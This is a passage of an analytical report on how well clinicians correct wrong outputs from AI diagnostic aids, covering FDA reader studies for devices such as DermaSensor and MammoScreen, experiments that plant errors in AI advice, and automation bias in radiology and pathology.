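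Evans and colleagues could not change the prevalence without also changing the setting, so something else about the laboratory may have helped the radiologists. But they argue that radiologists should, if anything, try harder when the patients appear to be real. Their explanation is that people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Other experiments suggest that they also stop searching sooner. In the formula, low prevalence therefore lowers both c for missed cancers and h for healthy women.

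The low-prevalence effect may level off when cancers are already rare, so results at 1 percent prevalence should not be extrapolated to one in 1,500. But there is little reason to expect the effect to disappear. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes it as stubborn and difficult to mitigate.

### Cases that are hard for both

A second check works best when the checker and the model fail on different cases. In the example from Amoei and colleagues, the clinician and the model are both wrong in 15 of 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 7, and the clinician working alone would be right in 68 of the model's 75 failures instead of 60. Amoei and colleagues also describe a software experiment from 1986, in which researchers ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed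 together much more often than independence predicted, because some inputs are harder than others.

The Norwegian data show the same pattern. When Hovda and colleagues set the software to clear 90 percent of examinations, it cleared 7 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 62 percent of the interval cancers, those diagnosed within two years of a screening that had not found them. If the software's misses were independent of the radiologists' misses, both would have missed about 358 of the 7,789 cancers. They both missed 1,116, about three times as many.

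That comparison overstates the overlap, because some of those tumours were not visible on the screening images and no reader could have corrected those misses. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists who re-examined the screening mammograms for 119 interval cancers found no sign of disease in 82.

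Another problem with the data makes the overlap look too small. Software can give an examination a high score because of a harmless spot in the breast rather than the cancer. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026), a study of patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers, the software gave 10 of 18 interval cancers an intermediate or high score but marked the right place in only 3.

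In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) counted a cancer as missed only if it was visible on an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had passed as normal, which avoided the problem of invisible tumours. Two AI models detected 83 and 80 percent of these cancers, compared with 90 and 87 percent of other cancers found at screening. The models therefore failed about 1.6 times as often on the cancers that radiologists had missed, but still detected most of them. This is better evidence of how much human and AI errors overlap, and it suggests that the overlap is moderate.

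### Why c and h change

The correction rate can fall when a device improves, even if the clinician's behavior stays the same. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) split cancers read with CADe software into easy and difficult ones and applied the same calculation. Their figures are illustrative, but they considered the orders of magnitude realistic.

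| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 90% | 10% |
| Software fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader finds an unmarked cancer (c) | 82% | 10% |
| Reader dismisses a marked cancer (h) | 14% | 40% |

With these figures, the reader finds 54 percent of the cancers that the software leaves unmarked and misses 18.9 percent of all cancers. If the maker cuts the software's failures on easy cancers by 90 percent, the software fails on 4.7 percent of cancers instead of 10.4 percent, but the reader still misses 18.7 percent. The correction rate drops from 54 to 20 percent because most of the remaining failures are difficult cases. Even if the software marked every cancer, the reader would dismiss 16.6 percent of them, and only a change in the reader could lower that figure.

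Readers may also change how they work. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, asked online volunteers to find a letter T among similar shapes with help from simulated software. As the software became very accurate, volunteers noticed its errors less often, and they had more trouble catching missed targets than false alarms. The volunteers were not clinicians, and the task was artificial. Strigini and colleagues point out that radiologists see so few missed cancers that they might never notice an improvement in the software, and so might not become less careful.

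Readers have an economic reason to check less. At the average of 69 seconds per woman in the English data, a reader would spend about 29 hours on cleared mammograms for each cancer among them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time between tasks. In the model, a better AI always improves the joint result if workers judge the AI correctly. If they overrate it, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse.

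Yin and colleagues prove that if an employer rewards people only for the accuracy of their final answers, the payment needed to keep them checking the AI grows without limit as its errors become rare. They propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for each one caught. The proof does not include radiologists' professional and legal reasons to be careful. Still, a hospital could plant test cases without changing anyone's pay, and Evans and colleagues suggested that their method of inserting cases could serve as a routine audit.

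A heavier workload leaves less time for each case, which probably lowers c. Its effect on h is harder to predict, because a hurried reader might accept more of the software's outputs, which would lower h, or dismiss flags after a quick glance, which would raise it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each output as either right or wrong, but real software may produce a score, or circle the wrong part of a breast that contains a cancer. The formula also ignores delay and the cost of the reader's time, and it gives a slow-growing tumour the same weight as an aggressive one. A hospital could calculate separate rates for the most serious errors, but it should not assume that people catch those more often than smaller ones. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), a non-medical experiment, people monitoring an algorithm adjusted 64 percent of its recommendations when the error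 was small and 60 percent when it was large.

The values are also hard to measure where they matter most. In the screening example, 10,000 examinations yield only six missed cancers from which to estimate c, and the hospital may not learn about them for a year or two. Researchers can instead use a test set with many cancers, but if readers miss more cancers when cancers are rare, such a test set will make them look better at correcting the software than they are in practice.

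## Reader studies submitted before marketing

Before a device goes on sale, makers usually test it in a multi-reader multi-case study, in which a group of clinicians reads the same set of old cases with and without the device.

### How a multi-reader multi-case study works

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives non-binding advice on reader studies for CADe software. It does not cover CADx or CADe/x software. Makers of those products generally run the same kind of study anyway, according to Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* (2025), which draws on 26 recent clearances.

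The maker collects cases, often from hospital archives. Disease is rare in screening, so the maker usually adds cases with the disease until they make up a third or a half of the set. FDA also accepts stress tests, which add unusually difficult cases, but advises against selecting cases by how the device performed on them. This keeps a maker from filling the set with the device's successes, but it also discourages adding extra device errors, which would be the most direct way to measure how often clinicians correct them.

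Each case needs a reference standard, the diagnosis that counts as correct. Innolitics reports that a consensus of radiologists is usually enough for computer-aided detection (CADe), while computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) may need a pathology report or long follow-up. One reason it gives for the difference is that human review mitigates detection errors. The assumption that clinicians catch mistakes therefore already lowers the standard of evidence used to identify those mistakes in CADe studies.

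Next, the readers interpret the cases with and without the device. If the software is meant as a second look, they can do both in one sitting. Each reader records an answer, sees the output and answers again. If the software shows its marks from the start, readers do the two readings in separate sittings, and FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks, called a washout period, so that they forget the images. The one-sitting design shows which answers changed after the reader saw the output. With a washout period, some answers will differ only because readers are inconsistent.

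Readers typically rate how suspicious each case looks, for example from 0 to 100. Counting every rating above a cut-off as positive gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity values, and moving the cut-off gives other pairs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ratings.

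The AUC suits enriched studies because its definition does not involve prevalence. But a patient's care depends on decisions, such as whether to order more tests, and the AUC does not show the threshold readers use to make them. FDA therefore recommends also reporting sensitivity and specificity based on readers' explicit decisions.

The main result is the average difference in AUC between aided and unaided reading. Other doctors or other patients would have given a somewhat different result, so the analysis has to treat both readers and cases as samples. In simplified form, the variance of the average difference is:

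σ²(readers)/R + σ²(cases)/N + σ²(rest)/(R × N)

Here R is the number of readers and N is the number of cases. The first term reflects how much the device's benefit varies between readers, the second how much it varies between cases, and the third all remaining variation. Adding readers does not reduce the second term, so having many readers cannot make up for a small set of cases.

### Results for three products

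DermaSensor is a handheld probe for physicians who are not dermatologists. It shines light on a suspicious skin lesion, analyses the light that scatters back, and displays either "Investigate Further" or "Monitor". The physician then decides whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. FDA granted the device's De Novo request in January 2024, creating a device type separate from the aids for skin cancer specialists. Innolitics' *DermaSensor* reproduces FDA's decision summary, which describes three reader studies.

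In the first study, 108 primary care physicians assessed images of 50 lesions, half of them malignant. With the device, their sensitivity rose from 82.0 to 91.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval extended 5.7 points either side of 91.4. It would have extended about 1 point if the 2,700 aided assessments of malignant lesions had been independent, but the same physicians were assessing the same 25 lesions.

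Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI, which FDA cleared in May 2026, marks nodules on chest CT scans while the radiologist reads them. In its study, 15 chest radiologists read 300 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart, according to the summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI*. FDA cleared MammoScreen 3, CADe/x software for mammograms, in August 2024. Its results come from Innolitics' *MammoScreen® (3)*.

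| Study | Readers | Cases | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermaSensor, all lesion types | 108 | 50, of which 25 malignant | 0.708 to 0.762 | 82.0% to 91.4% | 44.2% to 32.4% |
| DermaSensor, mostly pigmented lesions | 77 | 136, of which 69 malignant | 0.702 to 0.717 | 80.5% to 86.3% | 45.7% to 35.1% |
| DermaSensor, suspected melanoma | 118 | 100, of which 50 malignant | 0.630 to 0.671 | 73.7% to 81.8% | 44.2% to 38.6% |
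| Synapse Lung Nodule AI | 15 | 300, of which 100 with nodules | 0.768 to 0.835 | Not reported | Not reported |
| MammoScreen 3 | 23 | 240 | Up 0.074 | Up 8.6 points | Up 2.1 points |

Radiologists using MammoScreen 3 improved in both sensitivity and specificity, but physicians using DermaSensor referred more benign lesions as well as more malignant ones. FDA took the higher AUC to mean that the physicians' overall accuracy had improved. In the first DermaSensor study, however, where half the lesions were malignant, the share of correct referral decisions fell slightly, from 63.1 to 61.9 percent.

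FDA accepted the extra referrals because a missed cancer, especially a melanoma, does far more harm than a needless visit to a dermatologist. That is reasonable, but the enriched set understates how many more benign lesions physicians would refer for each additional cancer. For every 1,000 lesions in the first study's mix, physicians would refer 47 more cancers and 59 more benign lesions. DermaSensor's maker also ran a clinical study in primary care offices, where only 14.2 percent of 1,579 suspicious lesions were malignant. At that rate, with the same changes in sensitivity and specificity, physicians would refer 13 more cancers and 101 more benign lesions per 1,000.

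### Clearance without aided reading

Makers of CADt software commonly obtain clearance without testing how well clinicians read with it. Innolitics lists the usual measures as sensitivity, specificity and time to notification. For example, Innolitics' *MammoSightAI* reports that the evidence for that software, which FDA cleared in May 2026 to prioritise mammograms, included the algorithm's accuracy on old images and its processing time. Processing time measures how soon the software can send an alert, not how soon a radiologist responds.

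For CADe/x, the regulation requires evidence that readers do better with the software, but an updated product can rely on standalone tests. In FDA's (2026) summary for version 1.2 of Lunit INSIGHT DBT, which marks suspected breast cancers on 3D mammograms, the software alone had an AUC of 0.939 on 3,277 examinations. On another 258, its AUC was 0.943, compared with an average of 0.898 for 15 radiologists reading without it. The summary contains no results for radiologists reading with the new version.

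Version 1.2 adds a choice of three thresholds for marking a lesion and can fill in part of a report automatically. The software misses 8.9 percent of cancers at the default threshold and 18.5 percent at the highest, which produces far fewer false alarms. A radiologist who chooses the highest threshold therefore has to find about twice as many unmarked cancers. Lunit said the new features do not change the intended use or raise new questions of safety, but FDA's guidance on CADe lists the number of marks among the factors that can affect a clinician's performance.

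### Wrong outputs behind a good average

Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, and the software marks 90 of them. If the radiologist uses the software and reports only what it marks, the number found rises to 90. But if the radiologist alone would have found 6 of the 10 unmarked cancers, the net gain of 10 consists of 16 more cancers found and 6 lost. The correction rate for missed cancers is zero because the radiologist finds none of the 10 that the software missed.

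Real studies contain hints of such losses. In a study of the first version of MammoScreen, the average AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.798, but Innolitics reports that it rose for only 11 of the 14 radiologists. In DermaSensor's second study, average sensitivity for melanoma rose, but for two melanomas in patients with medium-brown skin (phototype IV) it fell from 72.7 to 57.8 percent. Two lesions are too few to say much about performance in that group, but they show that physicians' decisions on individual cancers can get worse while the average improves.

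For the same study, FDA came close to reporting the losses directly. It counted 248 decisions in which a physician changed from not referring a cancer to referring it, and 49 in which a physician changed the other way. FDA concluded that the device was about five times as likely to correct a decision as to harm one. These counts exclude benign lesions, for which the drop in specificity amounts to roughly 550 extra referrals.

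The ratio also does not measure how well physicians resisted false reassurance. To judge that, FDA would need to know how often the probe displayed "Monitor" for a cancer that the physician had already decided to refer. If this happened 60 times, 49 reversals would be alarming, but if it happened 500 times, they would suggest that physicians usually kept their decision to refer.

Comparing aided physicians with the probe alone suggests that physicians corrected some of its errors and added others. In the clinical study, the probe had a sensitivity of 95.5 percent and a specificity of 20.7 percent. Aided physicians in the first reader study had a sensitivity of 91.4 percent and a specificity of 32.4 percent. FDA noted that physicians may therefore offset some of the probe's false alarms. Their lower sensitivity suggests that they also dismissed some of its correct warnings. The comparison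 is only suggestive because the two studies used different sets of lesions.

Fujifilm's summary gives less detail. Its software produced 0.76 false marks per scan, or about 228 across the study. Fifteen radiologists could each accept or dismiss these marks, which gave about 3,400 chances to measure how often they followed a false one. The published summary does not report that rate, or how often radiologists found nodules that the software had missed. Radiologists took 46 seconds less per scan with the software, but some of the saving could come from searching less where there were no marks.

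### Reading under test conditions

Doctors in a reader study know that someone will check their answers and that their mistakes won't harm patients. They may also notice that disease is unusually common. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a laboratory session with many cancers than in ordinary work. But the important measure here is the difference between aided and unaided reading, which test conditions could distort in either direction. Alert readers may check the device more carefully than usual, or they may do so well unaided that the device can add little.

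A difficult case set can also inflate the benefit. RevealAI-Lung helps radiologists judge whether a lung nodule is malignant. In its study, according to Innolitics, their average AUC rose from 0.538 without the software, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.719 with it. Radiologists who do better than 0.538 in daily practice would have less to gain.

DermaSensor's unaided readers, who saw only images, had a sensitivity of 82.0 percent, close to the 83.0 percent of physicians who examined patients in the clinical study. The examining physicians' specificity was 10 points higher, perhaps because they could question the patient and examine the skin, or because the lesions were different.

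The reader studies also did not test how physicians respond when repeat scans of a lesion disagree, because physicians saw only one output per lesion. When other researchers scanned lesions twice with the probe, negative results agreed only 46 percent of the time. In practice, a physician who doubts a "Monitor" result can scan again and may well get the opposite answer.

The device also made physicians more confident. Ferris, Jaklitsch and colleagues report in *DERM-SUCCESS FDA Pivotal Study* that the share who were highly confident in their decisions rose from 36.8 to 53.4 percent in the first study. Since the share of correct decisions did not rise, some of that confidence was misplaced.

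### When the reference standard is uncertain

All of these results depend on the reference standard. DermaSensor's is fairly reliable, because physicians biopsied every lesion in the clinical study and specialists confirmed the diagnoses. For Synapse, three radiologists decided by majority which scans contained nodules. If two of them missed a nodule that the software correctly marked, the study would count the mark as a false positive, and would also count any reader who agreed with it as wrong.

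AI can introduce the opposite error. The algorithm and the reference standard can share mistakes if experts see the algorithm's output while labeling the test cases, or if the maker trains and tests the algorithm on labels from the same source. The study then scores readers as correct when they accept a shared mistake and as wrong when they catch it.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how much the choice of standard matters. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an algorithm. The algorithm had been trained on labels from the same public collection as the X-rays, and the researchers chose the images so that it was wrong on 15 of them. Its help raised the students' accuracy, measured against the collection's labels, from 60.4 to 65.3 percent.

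A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the labels or the algorithm's output. They classed 23 of the 50 as indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy measured against the panel's grades rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, a statistically insignificant increase in the main analysis.

Most of the original gain came from the indeterminate images, which the panel could not classify. Judged by the collection's labels, seeing the output changed 116 answers on these images from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong. On the clearer images, it changed 68 from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from steering students towards the collection's labels on the indeterminate images.

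This does not prove that the labels were wrong. The panel members often disagreed with one another, and Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the algorithm and the labels shared a tendency to miss disease. Students without medical training may also be easier to steer than radiologists. But the same problem could arise in a study with clinicians, because software can most easily change a reader's answer on borderline cases, where expert labels are also least reliable.

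### Whether old cases are enough

Lunde found that few authorised AI devices have a registered prospective trial, and even a prospective study may not test clinician review. In DermaSensor's clinical study of 1,005 patients, for example, the treating physicians did not see the probe's results.

In its guidance, FDA defends retrospective studies on practical grounds, since a trial of a rare disease may need too many patients. Breast screening illustrates the problem. A trial that assigns women to aided or unaided reading would need about 900 cancers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 80 to 85 percent. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, each group would need about 150,000 women, and few makers could afford a trial of that size before every clearance.

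A second defence is FDA's argument that adjunctive tools pose less risk, which would justify weaker evidence. But in its order on skin cancer aids, FDA said the new requirement for data collected after sale only partially addressed its advisers' concern that retrospective studies may not match real use.

Neither defence is as strong for a device like DermaSensor. Cancer is common enough among suspicious lesions in primary care for a trial of manageable size. A trial would need about 200 cancers in each group, or roughly 2,800 lesions in total, to detect the improvement in the first reader study, from 82.0 to 91.4 percent. It would need somewhat more if each physician contributed many lesions, but the maker had already enrolled 1,579 lesions to test the probe alone. Adjunctive use is a poor reason to skip such a trial, because the trial would help show whether physicians treat the result as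 only one piece of information.

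## Experiments that show clinicians wrong AI output

The reader studies that manufacturers submit rarely report what clinicians did when the device was wrong. Other researchers have measured this, either by planting errors in AI output or by selecting cases that a real system got wrong. In these experiments, clinicians corrected between about a fifth and two-thirds of the wrong outputs. They also rejected correct outputs, and with the most accurate system, this caused far more errors than accepting wrong outputs did.

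The correction rate is clinicians' accuracy on cases where the AI output is wrong, and the harmful override rate is their error rate on cases where it is correct. Neither rate shows whether the AI caused a mistake, because clinicians get some cases wrong with or without it. To find out, researchers also need to measure clinicians' accuracy on the same cases unaided.

### Physicians given wrong advice

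*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent in the group that received errors.

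The lower figure averages three cases with wrong advice and three with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on the sound advice, the second group was right in about 62 percent of the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the correction rate among physicians who saw an error was probably lower. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap between 62 and 90.5 percent may reflect the absence of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. ChatGPT is not a cleared diagnostic device, so this is evidence about physicians rather than about any class II product.

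In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) measured how clinicians performed without AI help. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and gave each of them nine cases, drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model scored how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the clinician decided whether to treat each condition. The researchers chose cases in which the model had misjudged at least one condition, rather than inventing errors.

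On conditions the model misjudged, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time alone and 50 percent of the time after seeing the model's scores. Each decision was whether to treat, so a correction rate of 50 percent is no better than chance. That rate is approximate because about 11 percent of the predictions in this set were correct. The AI caused only some of the errors, since clinicians working alone got 38 percent of these decisions wrong and the misleading scores raised that by 12 percentage points.

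Overtreatment and undertreatment both increased. Among patients without a condition, the share clinicians treated for it rose from 40 to 55 percent, and among those with it, the share left untreated rose from 31 to 41 percent. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), diagnostic accuracy also fell in an earlier vignette trial, published in 2023, in which the same group gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations.

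### Altered ratings on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale by how suspicious the images look. Filippo Pesapane's group in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. An AI system suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram, but the researchers moved 30 percent of the suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

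When radiologists saw the altered suggestion before forming a view, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings, or 36 percent. When they saw it after a first reading, they switched from a correct rating to the wrong one in 61 of 180. The correction rate when they saw the suggestion first was therefore at most 64 percent, and lower if some radiologists who ignored it were wrong anyway.

An earlier experiment found much greater deference. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it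 was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced ones.

These figures also give harmful override rates of 18 to 20 percent. With 30 percent of the suggestions wrong, the error formula gives the inexperienced radiologists a final error rate of 38 percent, so they would have made fewer errors by accepting every suggestion. The very experienced group's rate is 29 percent, only slightly lower than that of the simulated AI alone.

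### Real errors from an accurate system

The fullest data on naturally occurring errors come from lung pathology. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their own AI system with four senior and four junior pathologists. Each pathologist diagnosed 658 cases with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. The tasks included deciding whether tissue taken during surgery was malignant and identifying the origin of tumours that had spread.

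The pathologists diagnosed 83.2 percent of cases correctly without the AI and 91.7 percent with it. A product with these results would pass a test that requires clinicians to do better with the AI than without it. But the AI alone was right in 97.7 percent of the same cases, so adding the pathologists' review raised the error rate from 2.3 to 8.3 percent.

The eight pathologists each read the 15 cases that the AI got wrong, both with and without its output. With the output, they reached the right diagnosis in 26 of 120 readings, a correction rate of 22 percent. Without it, they were right in only 34 of 120, or 28 percent. Most of the AI's errors were on cases that the pathologists also found hard, so the difficulty of the cases may explain the low correction rate better than severe automation bias does.

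The 34 readings that the pathologists got right without the AI provide a better test of whether it misled them. When shown the AI's wrong output, they kept the right diagnosis in 22 and adopted the AI's error in 12, or 35 percent. Inconsistency between the two sessions cannot account for that, because when the AI was right, the pathologists went from a right diagnosis without it to a wrong one with it in only 20 of 4,347 readings. Still, 34 readings from a handful of cases give only a rough estimate.

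The pathologists made far more errors by rejecting correct AI output than by accepting wrong output. They ended with a wrong diagnosis in 344 of the 5,144 readings where the AI was right, a harmful override rate of 6.7 percent. In 324 of these, they had also been wrong without the AI and did not accept its correction. Even if they had corrected all 120 of the AI's errors, they would have finished with more errors than the AI made alone.

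At these rates, review would improve on the AI only if the AI were wrong in more than about 24 percent of cases. The pathologists still had some reason to be cautious, because an AI can perform worse on new patients than in earlier tests, and this one did on one task. Its AUC for predicting spread to the lymph nodes fell from 0.975 in the developers' own validation to 0.849 in consecutive patients.

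| Clinicians | AI outputs that were wrong | Unaided accuracy on those cases | Correction rate | Harmful override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' pathologists | 2.3% | 28% | 22% | 6.7% |
| Jabbour and colleagues' hospital clinicians | Cases chosen for errors | 62% | About 50% | Not reported |
| Physicians in the Pakistani trial | 50% in the group given errors | Not reported | About 62% | About 10% |
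| Pesapane's breast radiologists | 30% | Not reported | At most 64% | Not reported |
| Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists | 30% | Not reported | 20% | 20% |
| Dratsch's very experienced radiologists | 30% | Not reported | 46% | 18% |

The correction rates differ partly because the tasks differ. A clinician is more likely to guess correctly when choosing between two answers than when using a scale with several categories.

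### Correct output that clinicians reject

Radiologists have also underused accurate AI. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an algorithm's predictions. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though the algorithm was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own assessments, although both came from the same image.

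The effect of AI assistance varies widely between radiologists. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) analyzed chest X-ray data from 140 radiologists and found that AI helped some and hurt others. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the average result in a manufacturer's reader study applies to its own staff.

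Trials of language models show the same gap between how well the AI diagnoses alone and how much it helps physicians. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

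GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials found that physicians do benefit from AI. A 2025 trial by Goh's group found that GPT-4 improved physicians' scores on decisions about patient care, though physicians using it took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But *AI Consilium* reports that physicians with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either trial.

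Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields in their 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, and found this pattern well beyond medicine. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content tended to show gains. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A plausible reason is that people who know more than the AI can also tell when to overrule it.

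A more recent meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, seems more favourable. It found that clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several diagnostic measures, although results varied and publication bias was a substantial concern. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues compared aided clinicians with unaided ones, not with the AI alone.

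Results reported for "AI alone" can also depend on human work. In written cases, someone has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. In a chest imaging study described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, GPT-5 reached 76 percent accuracy from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while the older GPT-4o reached 27 percent from the images themselves. The models differed as well as the inputs, so the descriptions may explain only part of the gap.

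### When clinicians trust too much or too little

The same chest imaging study, led by Jiyoung Song in Seoul, examined why its 10 readers accepted or rejected the models' suggestions. Higher-quality explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but raised the odds that they accepted wrong ones by 71 percent. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a chest wall mass as a sarcoma and gave a persuasive account of the scan, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

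Overreliance also grows when an output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The absence of a mark is therefore especially easy to accept, because checking it means repeating the whole search.

Unwarranted rejection occurs when clinicians hold a firm view and the AI is more accurate than they are. They would often need to defer to it, but they cannot tell which of their own opinions are wrong. The lung pathologists improved most on the hardest third of cases, where their accuracy rose from 60 to 80 percent, but the AI was right in 94 percent of those cases. On the easiest third, where they were already right 99 percent of the time, the AI made almost no difference.

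Experience generally gives only partial protection against overreliance. Among Pesapane's radiologists, the least experienced followed 41.7 percent of the altered suggestions that they saw first, and the most experienced followed 30.0 percent, though each group contained only two people. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays before and after seeing an AI's output. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Jabbour and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter.

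In an older study, however, Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) found that CADe software raised sensitivity by 1.6 points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best (cited in Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*). Highly accurate readers make fewer errors for the software to correct and more correct judgements that it can lead them to change. Restricting a device to trained specialists, as FDA does for skin cancer aids, should therefore raise the correction rate, but it would not ensure that every specialist does better with the device.

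Some of this deference has little to do with AI. In *Do as AI Say* (2021), an experiment led by Gaube, clinicians received advice written by humans but sometimes labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy regardless of the label. A physician who consults a mistaken colleague faces a similar risk, although one software error can mislead physicians in many hospitals.

### Editing reports that AI has drafted

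Some newer systems write a draft radiology report, which the radiologist corrects and signs. Because the draft contains many statements, a radiologist can catch one error and miss another. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested this workflow with one radiologist, two trainees and 20 chest CT scans. They used GPT-4 to turn the original reports into simulated AI drafts and planted one to three errors in half of the drafts.

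Starting from a draft instead of a standard template cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. Final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with a draft and 0.38 with the template, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was too small to show that drafts are safe. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages, runs from 0.45 fewer errors per report with a draft to 0.23 more.

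Acosta and colleagues did not report how many planted errors remained in the final reports. About 15 of the 30 reports written from drafts began with at least one planted error, and those 30 reports ended with about 8 clinically significant errors in total. If every planted error was clinically significant, the readers must have removed around half of them or more. Some may not have been, in which case the readers may have removed fewer. Four of the researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company, one of them as a co-founder.

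Readers catch more errors when finding them is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study of 200 radiology reports seeded with errors such as omissions and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists found 89.3 percent of the errors, and less senior radiologists and trainees found 80.0 percent. Editing a draft is harder because a statement can read well and still not match the scan.

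Real AI drafts contain errors fairly often, though about as often as radiologists' reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found at least one incorrect sentence in 12.3 percent of AI reports and 11.0 percent of the originals. Omissions may be more common. One large study in the systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* put false-negative findings at 18.5 percent for AI drafts and 17.8 percent for radiologists' reports. Omissions are also harder for an editor to catch than false sentences, because nothing in the text points to them. Acosta and colleagues' drafting tool highlighted abnormal findings in the draft, right or wrong, but could not highlight findings that the draft left out.

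Radiologists may also edit less as they get used to a system. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study of five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays, in which the share of AI drafts approved without changes rose over time. The researchers saw this as a sign of growing confidence. It could mean that the radiologists had stopped making needless edits, or that they were checking less. Determining which would require counting the errors in the approved drafts.

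### How planted errors distort the results

These experiments differ from practice because planted errors are far more frequent than real ones and no patient comes to harm. Researchers plant errors because natural ones are scarce. Guo and colleagues, for example, got only 15 cases in which the AI was wrong from 5,264 aided readings. The differences from practice do not all bias the results in the same direction.

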